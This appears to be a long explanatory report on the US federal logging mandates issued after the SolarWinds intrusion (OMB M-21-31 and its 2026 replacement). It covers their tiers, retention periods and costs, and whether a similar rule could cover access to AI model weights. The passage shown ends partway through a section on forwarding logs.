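# US federal event-logging mandates after SolarWinds, and whether a similar rule could cover access to AI model weights

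## Why SolarWinds led to a federal logging mandate

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets spending and computing rules for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-21-31 in August 2021 in response to the SolarWinds intrusion. In that intrusion, Russian intelligence officers spent months inside the networks of US agencies before anyone in the government noticed. The memorandum ordered civilian agencies to record security events on their systems, keep the records for up to 30 months and give them to federal investigators on request. OMB replaced it in May 2026 with a less demanding memorandum, M-26-14.

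Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also hold files that a foreign intelligence service would want to copy. A similar rule could require them to record every access to those files. Whether that would work depends a good deal on how the federal rule went, and the federal rule is hard to understand without knowing about the intrusion that led to it.

### What an event log records

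An event log is a time-stamped record of something that happened on a computer system, such as a login or the reading of a file. Shalanda Young (2021), in *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents*, the text of M-21-31, listed the fields that each record had to contain where they applied. Young was OMB's acting director at the time. A login record built from that list might look like this, with the user, device and addresses all invented:

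```
timestamp        2020-06-14T03:12:07.482Z
event_id         LOGIN-0417
status           success
username         j.ortiz
device           3C:52:82:1A:9F:04
session_id       88f1c2
source_ip        203.0.113.45
destination_ip   198.51.100.20
```

The record shows that at 03:12 UTC on Sunday 14 June 2020, late Saturday evening in Washington, someone successfully logged in to an agency mail server from an outside address using the account j.ortiz. It identifies the account and the device but cannot show who was using them.

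On its own, this record is nearly useless, because people do check their mail on Saturday nights. It becomes useful when compared with other records, but a large agency produces too many for anyone to read. Agencies therefore send their logs to security information and event management (SIEM) software, which gathers logs from many systems and searches them for signs of attack. Suppose the SIEM also holds a record of j.ortiz logging in from Denver at 02:50, and the 03:12 address belongs to a network in Frankfurt. Nobody can travel between those cities in 22 minutes. Security staff call this pattern "impossible travel", and a SIEM can raise an alert whenever it appears.

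The alert goes to the security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. An analyst might find that Ortiz uses a private network service that routes traffic through Germany, and close the case. If Ortiz was asleep at the time, the analyst locks the account and uses the session number to find what else the intruder did.

Logs can be used live, or months later when investigators who have learned of a break-in search old records to work out what happened. OMB memo M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), sets these as separate objectives for agencies. In the SolarWinds case, the government did badly at using logs live and only partly succeeded in using them to investigate afterward.

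### How the intruders got in and how long they stayed

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that administrators use to monitor and manage their networks. Orion needs to see and control a lot of equipment, so customers commonly gave it powerful accounts across the whole network, which anyone who controlled Orion could also use.

The attackers reached SolarWinds' customers through the company's software build process, where they added a malicious version of one Orion file. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* explains that the file was then signed with SolarWinds' genuine code-signing certificate, which customers' computers use to check that software comes from its vendor. (CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian agencies' networks.) Customers installed the update as they would any other patch. The hidden code then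 contacted an internet domain the attackers controlled, using a separate address for each victim and traffic that mimicked Orion's own. The replies could direct it to another server, through which the attackers continued their attack on the victims that interested them.

In *Understanding and Responding to the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack*, CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales (2021), told a Senate committee that nearly 18,000 organizations had received the malicious version of SolarWinds' software, by the company's own count. Wales called these organizations "exposed" and used "compromised" only for the much smaller number whose networks the attackers had entered through the back door. Nine federal agencies were among those compromised.

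The attackers' main target inside those networks seems to have been email. CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* describes one method, in which the attackers stole the certificate that an organization's login system uses to sign tokens, the digital passes that show other services a user has already logged in. They could then forge tokens that Microsoft's cloud services accepted without a password or second factor. CISA also found that the attackers had reached some victims without SolarWinds, by guessing passwords or using poorly secured administrator credentials.

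Depending on what counts as the start, the attackers went unnoticed for about nine to fifteen months before the government learned of the campaign in early December 2020. Wales dated the whole campaign to at least September 2019. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, puts the first tampering with the Orion file in February 2020, in *Implementation of Executive Order Requirements Is Essential to Address Key Actions* (2024). CISA's alert dates the compromises of agencies and companies to at least March 2020.

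Federal cybersecurity officials did not know about the SolarWinds hack until a private security company identified it, according to a Senate Intelligence Committee assessment that The Washington Times (2021) reported.

### What investigators could not establish

On 13 December 2020, CISA's *Mitigate SolarWinds Orion Code Compromise* ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions of Orion. Within 72 hours, every agency that had reported running one had taken it offline. It was much harder to work out what the attackers had done before then.

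Some evidence of the intrusion was never recorded. The attackers added their own credentials to applications already in their victims' Microsoft cloud accounts and collected data through programming interfaces, which left little trace. This access looked like ordinary use by the mailbox's owner, and CISA noted that Microsoft 365 did not log such access at every licence level. An agency without the right licence might know that an intruder could have opened a mailbox but have no record of whether the intruder did.

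Other evidence was scattered across agencies. At a second hearing on 11 May 2021, Wales told senators that CISA's own monitoring had traditionally covered only internet traffic (Wales, 2021, *Prevention, Response, and Recovery*). Each agency monitored its own internal systems and cloud accounts, and cloud security standards varied by contract and vendor. No central team could follow one intruder across nine agencies from a single set of records.

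Wales told the March hearing that the government knew of Microsoft 365 break-ins older than the Orion back door, and that it was still unknown how the attackers had first got in. He gave no reason, but expired logs are an obvious possible explanation. After the attack, CISA advised Orion's users to keep the relevant logs for at least 180 days in a separate central store. An agency that had deleted its logs at exactly 180 days would, on the day of the shutdown order, have held records back to 16 June 2020. The invented Ortiz login would have been deleted two days before the order, and all records from the first nine months of the campaign would also have been gone. Routine deletion could therefore have destroyed the evidence, though this calculation does not show that it did.

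Gaps like these affected how agencies could recover, because CISA sorted networks by what their owners could demonstrate. If an agency could prove by forensic analysis that the tampered software had done no more than make its first contact, it could rebuild Orion and carry on. If there was evidence that the attackers had gone further, the agency had to keep the affected machines disconnected and consult CISA. CISA warned that fully evicting the attackers meant cutting the whole network off from the internet for three to five days. An agency with poor records could not prove that it belonged in the milder category.

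Better logs would not have stopped the attack, because the update carried a valid signature. Detection would also have been difficult. The attackers often worked from servers with addresses in the victim's own country, so a simple test like the Denver and Frankfurt one would have missed much of what they did, and a forged pass looks valid to the service that accepts it. CISA thought that catching such an intruder required noticing when an account did something outside its owner's normal duties, such as a personnel account opening a database of cyber threats. That requires both logs and people who know what normal activity looks like. The case for a mandate was stronger for investigating attacks, and Wales made it cautiously in March, saying that a common baseline of security controls, with a focus on logging and retention, "may be necessary" across cloud environments.

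### From statute to memorandum

The White House could impose such a baseline under existing law. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) made OMB's director responsible for overseeing agencies' information security. Under the United States Code's *Information Security* (2021) subchapter, which codifies the act, the director develops security policies and requires agencies to protect their information in proportion to the harm a breach would do. This power extends to systems that contractors run for an agency. Agencies must comply with these policies, as GAO's *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023) notes. The Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes CISA, administers the policies.

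President Biden issued Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, the day after Wales's second hearing. GAO attributes the order in part to SolarWinds. The order covers much more than logs, including the security of software that agencies buy and tools for detecting attacks on individual computers (Federal Register, 2021). Section 8, on logging, gave the Department of Homeland Security 14 days to recommend which logs agencies should keep, for how long, and how to protect them. The recommendations had to include a requirement that agencies give logs to CISA and the FBI on request. OMB then had 90 days from receiving the recommendations to turn them into policy. That policy had to give each agency's top security operations center central access to the logs.

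Biden also told OMB to work with agency heads to ensure that agencies had adequate resources to meet these requirements, a provision that later became important.

Young signed M-21-31 on 27 August 2021, 107 days after the order, and named SolarWinds in its first sentence. The memorandum rated agencies on four tiers and gave them two years to reach the highest. Only three of the 23 civilian agencies that GAO examined met that deadline. Vought later said the memorandum had improved basic capabilities but that some of its requirements were unworkable for most agencies.

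| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August 2021 | OMB issues M-21-31 |
| 27 August 2023 | Deadline for agencies to reach the highest tier |
| 22 May 2026 | OMB rescinds M-21-31 and issues M-26-14 |

M-21-31 bound the civilian executive branch, which Wales said had 102 departments and agencies. It covered systems on an agency's own premises and those hosted for it by outside companies, such as cloud providers.

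The mandate did not apply to national security systems. The United States Code defines these to include systems that are used for intelligence work, handle codes and ciphers related to national security, command military forces, form part of a weapon, or hold classified information. Systems critical to a military or intelligence mission also count, though routine payroll, finance, logistics and personnel systems do not qualify on that ground. The executive order's definition, which Young adopted, added systems run by or for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies if a compromise of those systems would have a debilitating effect on the agencies' missions.

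National security systems were exempt from the civilian requirements, including those for logging, but Biden used section 9 of the order to give the Secretary of Defense 60 days to adopt requirements for them that were at least as strong, with exceptions allowed where a mission demanded them. OMB has limited authority over such systems under FISMA, so defense and intelligence agencies wrote their own rules.

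### Why a developer would want the same record for model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model.

Copying also leaves the originals in place, so someone could steal a developer's most valuable files without the developer finding anything missing. If the developer later suspected an intrusion, it would need to establish what agencies had to establish in December 2020, including which accounts had opened the files, since when, and whether anyone had copied data out. It could do so only from records made at the time. M-26-14 requires similar records for government data. Agencies must keep logs that let them identify the items someone accessed, modified or destroyed, and work out how much data an incident affected.

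A developer should record every weight access event, meaning any reading, copying, decrypting, moving or deleting of model weights by a person or a program. Programs should be included because the SolarWinds attackers came in through trusted management software and read mail using credentials attached to applications. A log of human logins would have missed much of that activity.

However, an OMB memorandum cannot order a developer to keep such a log for its own models, because FISMA covers a private company only where it handles information or runs systems on an agency's behalf. For the same reason, M-21-31 did not cover SolarWinds' build servers, where the tampering took place.

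## Deciding what to log under M-21-31

In Appendix C of M-21-31, Young gave agencies a table with 58 rows of logs they had to collect. Each row had a rank, and the ranks set the order in which agencies had to start collecting. The most useful logs came first, but many of them were also the most laborious to collect.

### Tiers and deadlines

Young called the ranks criticality levels. Level 0 logs were the most useful for detecting threats and level 3 logs the least. A separate scale of event logging tiers, EL0 to EL3, graded whole agencies on how many of those levels they covered. The two scales are easy to confuse because they run in opposite directions, with EL0 being a failing grade.

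| Tier | Rating | Logs the agency was keeping | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EL0 | Not effective | Only some of level 0, or none | None |
| EL1 | Basic | All of level 0 | 27 August 2022 |
| EL2 | Intermediate | Levels 0, 1 and 2 | 27 February 2023 |
| EL3 | Advanced | All four levels | 27 August 2023 |

Young set the deadlines at one year, 18 months and two years after the memorandum. The calendar dates come from GAO's December 2023 audit, *Cybersecurity*. Agencies first had 60 days to grade themselves, identify what they lacked and send OMB their plans and estimates. Each grade covered an agency and all its components, so one bureau with incomplete logs could keep a whole department at EL0.

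### What Appendix C listed

Level 0 covered accounts, networks, operating systems and cloud services. Agencies had to record when someone created an account or used a credential. On Windows machines, they had to log, among other things, each program that started and each file that someone opened. They also had to log Domain Name System (DNS) queries and their answers, which translate names, such as a website's, into numerical addresses.

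The high ranking of DNS makes sense because an agency with complete DNS logs could have searched them for the SolarWinds back door's domain as soon as someone identified it, and found which of its machines had contacted it.

Level 1 included the connections that firewalls allowed or blocked, database queries, and the results of software vulnerability scans, even those that found nothing. Level 2 included the sender, recipient and subject of emails that a filter had acted on, and full packet capture, which is a copy of the network traffic itself. Level 3 had only four rows, which covered mainframes, changes to the spam filter's dictionary, software updates, and events in clusters of containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run).

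The low ranking of software updates is surprising, because SolarWinds' customers had let the attackers in by installing one. Young probably ranked logs by their value for detecting threats. A record of a signed update from its usual vendor would have alerted nobody in early 2020, but it would have been very useful that December, when agencies needed to know which machines had installed the compromised version and when. Some level 0 rows did cover installations, such as Linux's package logs, so the gap was smaller than the ranking suggests. Still, the memorandum's title refers to improving investigation, and a ranking made for investigators might have put software updates higher. It might also have moved up the records of access to digital certificates, which were at level 1, below the reputation scores that mail servers give to senders.

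The table is also unclear in places. Firewall logs appear in a general row at level 0 and again, in detail, at level 1, so an agency could reasonably wonder how much firewall data EL1 required. The level 2 row for data loss prevention (tools that watch for sensitive data leaving the network) lists a description of malicious code and "signature updates". Those fields come from the antivirus row, and someone seems to have pasted them in. In 2026, Vought replaced the table with a list of eleven activities that an agency's logs must support.

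### Why the "basic" tier was the heaviest step

Level 0 had 22 rows and level 1 had 23, but the rows differed enormously in size, so the similar counts don't mean the two levels were equally demanding.

Eleven of the level 0 rows dealt with networks, five with cloud services, three with operating systems, two with accounts and one with email. The three operating system rows applied to almost every laptop and server an agency owned. The one row for Amazon's cloud listed nine services, and AWS's *What US federal customers need to know about memorandum M-21-31* told agencies to turn on logging for all nine in every region and account within scope. Google's row listed 17 kinds of log. By comparison, a level 1 row such as vulnerability scanning covered one periodic activity.

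Collecting level 0 logs was only one of ten requirements at EL1. By the first deadline, agencies also had to forward their logs to a central system, protect them from tampering and be ready to hand them to investigators. EL2 added four requirements and EL3 five.

One official told GAO that his agency collected just over 7 terabytes of logs a day and would have to collect 70 to comply. His estimate does not separate EL1 from the higher tiers, but the agencies' grades suggest that reaching EL1 was the main difficulty. In August 2023, a year after the EL1 deadline, 17 of the 23 agencies were at EL0, three were at EL1, and three were at EL3.

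Young could have split level 0 into smaller steps. CISA more or less did so later, after the deadline for finishing it had passed.

### CISA's order of work

CISA gave agencies a guide to prioritizing their logs in December 2022 and prepared to publish it the following February, according to Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023). The guide recommended starting with three kinds of system: "high value assets", whose loss would do an agency serious harm; "high impact" systems, where a breach would have severe effects; and the agency's main office network. Within those, it advised agencies to focus on the services that check logins and anything reachable from the internet.

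Young had already told agencies to begin with high value and high impact systems. CISA's more useful addition was an order of priority for the level 0 logs themselves. The right-hand column below compares CISA's list with Appendix C and gives examples of what an agency following the list would have left until later.

| CISA's order | Start with | Level 0 logs left for later |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accounts | Changes to credentials and each use of them | Recordings of administrators' sessions |
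| 2. Operating systems | Logins, new processes, typed commands, removable drives | File access, clearing of audit logs |
| 3. Networks | DNS, address assignments, firewalls | Wi-Fi, routing changes, web proxies |
| 4. Cloud services in general | Any use of emergency accounts | Key changes, file access, changes to logging policy |
| 5. Amazon | CloudTrail, its log of account activity | Storage access logs and seven other services |
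| 6. Microsoft Azure | Directory and activity logs | None |
| 7. Microsoft 365 | The unified audit log, with advanced features | None |
| 8. Google | Administrators' actions | Data access and storage logs |

The seventh entry presumably reflects SolarWinds, when some agencies may have lacked the Microsoft licences that recorded access to mailboxes.

CISA seems to have considered incident investigation as well as detection. A spokesperson told Nextgov that records of new processes, sign-ins, DNS queries and firewall activity gave "significant value in incident response". All of these records are in the first three entries.

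To reach EL1, an agency still needed every level 0 log, including those not on the list. An agency that had completed all eight entries could therefore remain at EL0 if its Wi-Fi logs fell short of the requirement.

### One record, field by field

Having the right kind of log was not enough, because each record also had to contain the fields on Young's list. The Ortiz login record showed eight of them. For the full list, take another invented case. At 10:42 p.m. on 9 March 2022, a backup program in Washington opens a file of benefit claims on its agency's internal storage server. The server's record of this might contain the following:

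| Required field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | 2022-03-10T03:42:07.315Z | Time of the event, to the millisecond |
| Status for the event type | success | The program opened the file |
| Device identifier | 00:00:5E:00:53:1A | Network card of the requesting machine |
| Session or transaction ID | 5d20b7 | Links this record to others from the session |
| Autonomous system number | Not applicable | Would identify an outside network's operator |
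| Source address (IPv4) | 10.20.4.17 | The requesting machine |
| Destination address (IPv4) | 10.20.9.80 | The storage server |
| Source and destination (IPv6) | Not applicable | Newer address format, unused here |
| Status code | 200 | A web server's code for a successful request |
| Response time | 184 ms | How long the server took to answer |
| Additional headers | user-agent: backup-client/4.2 | The requesting program's name and version |
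| Username | svc-backup | The program's own account |
| Command executed | GET /claims/2022-q1.csv | The request, including the file's name |
| Event identifier | FILE-READ | A label for this type of event |

Young wanted the data in key-value pairs where possible, such as `username=svc-backup`, so that software could locate each field reliably. Agencies also had to turn off a common privacy feature that randomly changes the address of a machine's network card, because it would have made the device identifier useless.

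The required fields did not include the amount of data transferred, so an investigator could learn from this record that the program had opened the claims file, but not how much of it had left the server. Network flow logs, which summarize the connections between machines, could help, but they were a separate level 0 item, and someone would have to match them to this record by time and address.

Matching records requires comparable timestamps. The record above is dated 10 March because it uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), marked by the final Z, and Washington was five hours behind. Young also accepted local time with the difference from UTC attached, in this case `2022-03-09T22:42:07.315-05:00`. Without either marker, simultaneous events logged in local time in Washington and Denver would appear two hours apart.

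Agencies had to set their clocks by GPS or, if they could not, by the authenticated time service of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They could use public, unauthenticated time servers only as a last resort. Someone who tampered with an unauthenticated time signal could shift an agency's clocks and scramble the order of events in its logs. Agencies also used a lot of commercial software that wrote timestamps in other formats, so they had to convert those records before loading them into the SIEM or long-term storage.

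Cloud.gov, a hosting platform that the General Services Administration runs for other agencies, synchronized its clocks with NIST's servers, Young's second choice, according to its page *M-21-31 compliance*. It planned to switch to a GPS-based source once FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services, allowed the change. A later page, *OMB M-21-31 Logging Compliance*, lists the fields that Cloud.gov captures automatically, which include the time, the addresses, the user and the action, but not session or device identifiers. Agencies have to make their own applications supply the remaining fields. Without a session identifier, it is much harder to follow an intruder from one action to the next.

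### Duties beyond collecting logs

M-21-31 also required agencies to use their logs. At EL1, they had to build a passive DNS system, which records the addresses that each domain name has led to over time. They had to use it to produce a daily list of sites that their staff commonly visited but that were not on general lists of popular domains, and either send the list to CISA or give CISA automatic access to it. The list would help analysts tell an obscure but legitimate site from an attacker's server. *M-21-31 compliance* scheduled Cloud.gov's passive DNS for 2023, at least four months after the EL1 deadline.

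Agencies had to plan for user behavior monitoring at EL1 and have it running at EL3. The software uses machine learning to flag unusual actions by an account. Young required it to detect, at a minimum, stolen credentials, compromised administrators, improper access to assets, compromised machines, and lateral movement (an intruder moving from one machine to others). It had to cover programs' accounts as well as people's. If the backup program in the example normally read the claims file at night, the software might raise an alert when the program read it at noon from an unfamiliar machine.

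Young set the same two stages for automated playbooks, which are steps that software carries out when it detects a likely attack. A playbook for a stolen password might lock the account, collect every record from its current session and call an analyst. At EL3, agencies had to send CISA any changes to their playbooks within one business day.

At EL2, an agency had to document the structure of the logs produced by any software written by or for it, send the document to CISA and post it on Data.gov, the government's public data site. An outside investigator could then read the logs without first working out what each field meant. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a small foreign-aid agency, issued its *M-21-31- MCC MIS Log Schema Format* in August 2024, almost 18 months after the EL2 deadline. An intruder can also read a published document and learn what a system does not record, and CISA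 could have had most of the benefit from a private copy.

Encrypted traffic caused more confusion. Appendix C called for decrypted packet captures at level 2, which seemed to mean that agencies had to decrypt everything crossing their networks. But elsewhere in the memorandum, Young told agencies that did not fully inspect traffic to log whatever metadata they had. CISA clarified in its guide, as Nextgov reported, that agencies did not have to break encryption, but that any agency already decrypting traffic had to log the decrypted version. An agency with better inspection tools therefore had more to collect. If an agency did not decrypt traffic, its packet captures would show the packets' size and destination but not their contents, and CISA suggested filtering out such traffic to save space.

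### The logs that matter most for a secret file

An organization might keep one extremely sensitive file, such as an agency's list of informants or a frontier developer's model weights, encrypted in cloud storage. If someone stole that file, most of Appendix C would help only indirectly. The most relevant items are in a single level 0 row on cloud environments, which includes changes to key management, access to stored files and changes to logging policies.

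An encrypted file is useless without its key, so an intruder may begin by changing who is allowed to use the key. A record of that change could give the earliest warning of a theft. However, in this item Young asked agencies to log changes to keys and did not mention logging their use. An employee who already had permission could decrypt the file without being logged under this item.

Catching that employee would depend on the file access log. Young paired the log with file hashes, short codes that software computes from a file's contents. If a copy later turned up under another name, its hash would still match the original's.

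An intruder with enough privileges could turn off file access logging before copying anything, so changes to logging policies also need a record. The same row covered changes to the rules that trigger alerts, with the note "Audit the Auditor".

An agency that worked through the entries in CISA's order would have reached these items late, because the general cloud entry named only emergency accounts. Turning on Amazon's CloudTrail, the fifth entry, would have filled part of the gap. AWS's *WKLD.07* explains that CloudTrail by default records events that create, modify or delete resources. These should include many changes to keys and logging settings. By default, CloudTrail does not record reads or writes of individual files.

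Customers have to turn on CloudTrail's data event logging themselves and pay extra for it, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. AWS advises doing so for any storage that holds sensitive data. Customers can choose to log only writes, which produces fewer records but would miss a theft, because copying a file out of storage only requires reading it. Appendix C formally addressed this gap by requiring Amazon's separate storage access logs at level 0, but CISA's list left those out too. A developer that kept its weights in Amazon's storage and relied on CloudTrail's default settings could find out who had created the storage, but not who had copied the weights.

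## How long logs had to be kept and what that cost

Agencies had to keep most logs for 30 months. Young required 12 months in active storage, which makes frequent use easy, followed by 18 months in cold storage, which costs less but still allows some access. AWS told its federal customers that they could open logs in active storage instantly and retrieve those in cold storage on request. It suggested a version of S3, its standard storage service, for the first year and its Glacier archive for the rest.

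### One period for almost every log

The 30-month period applied to 55 of the 58 rows in Appendix C. The other three rows were exceptions.

| Row in Appendix C | Active storage | Cold storage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 of the 58 rows | 12 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| Google's cloud | 6 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| Full packet capture | 72 hours | None | 72 hours |
| Events in clusters of containers | No period given | No period given | Unclear |

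The higher tiers added more kinds of log, but the retention period stayed the same. To reach EL1, an agency had to keep its level 0 logs for 30 months. At EL3, it also had to keep changes to the spam filter's dictionary for 30 months. People sometimes think that the period rose with the tier, and GAO may have encouraged this by writing that each tier had specific requirements, including the minimum time for keeping data.

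Packet captures needed an exception because they are enormous. A single network link carrying a steady 10 gigabits per second produces about 108 terabytes of captures a day. Keeping them for three days takes 324 terabytes of storage, while keeping them for 30 months would take almost 99 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). The short retention period meant that captures could help only with an intrusion that someone noticed almost immediately. After three days, an investigator might still have a flow log showing that two machines had connected, but no record of what they had sent each other.

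Young gave no reason for the shorter active period for Google's logs. Google's office software has kept many of its own audit logs for six months by default, which may be where the figure came from. The container row's retention field repeats the row's title, "Container - Cluster/Pod Events", instead of giving a period, which looks like another pasting mistake. An agency had to meet this row's requirements to reach EL3, and its safest guess for the period would have been 30 months.

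All of these periods were minimums. AWS told customers of Control Tower, its service for managing many accounts at once, to set the service's log retention to 1,000 days, almost three months more than Young required.

### What the extra months could show

The SolarWinds attackers had been active for about 15 months when the government found out. If an agency had already been following M-21-31 on 13 December 2020, the day of the shutdown order, its active storage would have gone back to 13 December 2019, far enough to cover the tampering with the Orion file and the break-ins that followed in the spring. Logs from the start of the campaign in September 2019 would have been in cold storage, which would have gone back to June 2018.

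The invented Ortiz login of 14 June 2020 would have stayed in active storage until June 2021 and in cold storage until December 2022.

Records from before September 2019 would have had some value too. Investigators did not know how the attackers had first got in, and an agency needs logs from a given month to show that no intruder was present then. Investigators can also use older logs to see what an account normally did before anyone misused it. But they are less likely to need a record as it ages, which is a good reason to move it to cheaper storage after a year.

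Agencies could not create old logs retroactively, so an archive took 30 months to fill. A log turned on the day Young signed the memorandum would first have held 30 months of records in late February 2024, six months after the deadline for EL3. For any log turned on after 22 November 2023, Vought rescinded the memorandum before 30 months had passed. Storage bills grew as the archive filled, so an agency could reach EL3 on time before it was paying the full cost.

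### From 7 terabytes a day to 70

The official who told GAO that his agency would have to go from 7 terabytes of logs a day to 70 also said that it kept its logs for one year. The amounts in storage at any one time would be:

```
Before:   7 TB a day x 365 days    =  2,555 TB, or about 2.6 petabytes
After:   70 TB a day x 912.5 days  = 63,875 TB, or about 64 petabytes
```

The agency would hold 25 times as much data, because it would keep ten times the daily volume for two and a half times as long. The second figure assumes that all 70 terabytes were ordinary logs. If much of that data consisted of packet captures, which the agency could delete after three days, the total would be much lower.

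An official at another agency told GAO the agency already collected over 13 billion logs a day, or almost 15 terabytes, so the average record was a little over one kilobyte. At that size, 64 petabytes would hold roughly 55 trillion records. Seventeen of the 23 agencies told GAO they needed more storage to meet the requirements.

Cloud prices vary by region and change over time, so the estimates here use round numbers of 2 cents per gigabyte a month for active storage and 0.4 cents for cold storage. These are close to Amazon's list prices in recent years for large amounts of data in its ordinary US regions, using standard S3 and the middle-priced version of Glacier. Amazon's regions for government data cost more, but text logs compress well, which could cut the bill considerably.

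At these prices, once the archive was full, the agency would spend about $6.1 million a year on active storage and $1.8 million on cold storage. The cold archive would hold 50% more data than the active one for less than a third of the price. Keeping all 30 months in active storage would cost $15.3 million a year.

### Paying to search the logs

Storage was probably the smaller part of the cost. Many SIEM vendors charge for each gigabyte of logs that their software takes in, usually measured before compression. List prices have often been several dollars a gigabyte, though big customers negotiate discounts. The table below assumes a low price of $1 a gigabyte, and that the agency in GAO's example kept its original logs in active storage and sent everything to its SIEM. The middle column shows the case where the agency kept its logs longer but collected nothing new.

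| Yearly cost | 7 TB a day, kept 12 months | 7 TB a day, kept 30 months | 70 TB a day, kept 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active storage | $0.6 million | $0.6 million | $6.1 million |
| Cold storage | None | $0.2 million | $1.8 million |
| SIEM | $2.6 million | $2.6 million | $25.6 million |
| Total | $3.2 million | $3.4 million | $33.5 million |

The amount of log data agencies had to collect under M-21-31 affected the cost far more than the long retention period did, although the retention period is the memo's most conspicuous number. Keeping the same logs for another 18 months would have raised the total cost by about 6 percent. Collecting ten times as much data would then have multiplied that total by ten.

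The agency could save money by sending only its most useful logs to the SIEM and putting the rest straight into bulk storage. Sending 7 of its 70 terabytes to the SIEM would cut its total yearly cost from $33.5 million to about $10.5 million. It is unclear whether Young allowed this, because agencies had to forward "all required logging data" in near real time to centralized systems for SIEM, bulk storage "and other analytical workflows or services". A cautious agency could read that as an order to send all the required data to every one of those systems.

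The SIEM's automatic alerts cannot cover logs left out of it. If investigators later needed to search one month of the agency's logs in the SIEM, they might have to load 2.1 petabytes, which would cost $2.1 million at the same rate. They would do better to identify the relevant machines and dates first and load only those logs. Cloud providers also commonly charge for taking data out of an archive, and a large retrieval can take hours.

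These estimates do not include salaries. One official told GAO that his agency would need to triple the size of the team to manage and analyze the extra data.

### What agencies asked for and spent

No government-wide total for the cost of M-21-31 seems to be public. OMB should have been able to compile one from the estimates that agencies had to send it. An OMB official told GAO that the office had met with companies to understand the costs and had helped agencies budget for logging. Multiplying the example above by 23, the number of agencies GAO examined, would not give a sensible total, because they ranged in size from the National Science Foundation to the Department of Veterans Affairs.

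Public budget documents tend to combine logging with other security work. In the *Justice Information Sharing Technology FY 2025 Performance Budget* (2024), the Department of Justice asked Congress for $51.5 million for cybersecurity improvements that included event logging across its devices, better cloud security, and a move to checking each user's identity before granting access to applications and data. The total doesn't show how much logging alone would cost.

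Even so, the budget calendar fitted the deadlines badly. The Department of Justice made the request in March 2024, for a fiscal year starting that October, but the deadline for EL3 had passed in August 2023 with the department still at EL0. The package would have added more than a third to the account that would pay for it, which had $138 million in 2023 and was still at that level under the stopgap funding of early 2024.

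The Department of Agriculture got money sooner, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal program that pays for agencies' technology upgrades outside their normal budgets. According to the fund's *Network monitoring, detection, and response*, the department received $4,406,842 for a project that began in May 2022. FedScoop's *Cyberattack led USDA to seek $4.4M from TMF for threat monitoring* reported that the department had found a gap in its security operations during the SolarWinds breach. Its security chief, Ja'Nelle DeVore, said that the breach had not directly affected the department but that a related attack had led it to seek the money.

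Agriculture was one of the three agencies that reached EL3 on time, but its $4.4 million award is not a measure of what compliance cost. The award paid for tools to hunt for intruders and see more of the activity in encrypted traffic, among other things, and the department had consolidated its security operations before M-21-31 existed.

Some of the cost fell on vendors. In 2024, CISA and Microsoft tested free access to advanced logs with a handful of agencies and later extended it to all of them, Federal News Network reported. This gave agencies the mailbox records that some Microsoft licences had left out. Agencies still had to store and search the logs.

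### OMB's verdict on the cost

In May 2026, Vought wrote that keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. M-26-14 gives no figures for what the logs had cost or how often anyone had used them. But GovCIO Media & Research's *OMB Shifts Federal Cyber Logging Rules to Risk-Based Security* reports that many federal security leaders had found the old rule costly and hard to carry out. Hemant Baidwan, a former acting security chief at the Department of Homeland Security who now works for the company Knox Systems, told the outlet that agencies' security chiefs had wanted a change for some time.

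The arithmetic supports Vought on the quantity of logs. An agency that must go from logging 7 terabytes a day to 70 will struggle to pay for it, and much of the new data will probably never be useful. The case against keeping logs for a long time is weaker, because the last 18 months of storage account for only about 5 percent of the yearly cost in the worked example. Vought nevertheless cut the minimum to six months searchable and one year retrievable, even though he warned in the same memorandum of intruders who use automation and AI to stay undetected for "a substantial period of time". With a one-year limit, an agency responding to SolarWinds could have lost its records of roughly the first three months of the campaign.

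Other criticism concerned the timing. Vought rescinded M-21-31 immediately but gave CISA 90 days to publish its new guidance, and agencies another 90 days after that to submit their plans. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, worked on cyber policy in the Biden White House. He told CyberScoop (*White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging*, 2026) that the delay gave agencies a reason not to budget for logging for six months or more. An agency that stopped collecting a log during that time would have a permanent gap in its records.

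Young could have made M-21-31 much cheaper by basing each log's retention period on its criticality level. If the agency in the example had kept the most useful tenth of its logs for the full 30 months, sent only those to its SIEM, and deleted the rest after six months in active storage, it would have spent about $6.1 million a year instead of $33.5 million.

Choosing the right tenth would be difficult. Young ranked software updates lowest, so under a rule that followed her ranking, agencies would have deleted the record of a tampered Orion update from spring 2020 before the government learned of the attack that December. A better rule would base the retention period on a log's usefulness to investigators and its size. Records of software updates are small, so an agency could keep them for years at little cost.

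## Giving investigators access and keeping logs intact

A log is much less useful if it stays on the machine that made it, because an intruder who takes over the machine can delete the log, and security staff elsewhere cannot compare it with their own logs. M-21-31 therefore set rules for forwarding, sharing and protecting logs.

### From the server to the department's top SOC

In the hypothetical example, a backup program opened a file of benefit claims at 10:42 p.m. on 9 March 2022. The storage server ran Windows and belonged to a component, a bureau within a larger department.

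The server first writes the record to its own disk. Software on the server then encrypts a copy and forwards it to a collector, a machine that receives logs from many others. Young required agencies to automate this step and to do it in near real time, but set no limit in seconds. Agencies also had to be able to replay the original log. This mattered because SIEM software often converts records into its own format and can lose details.

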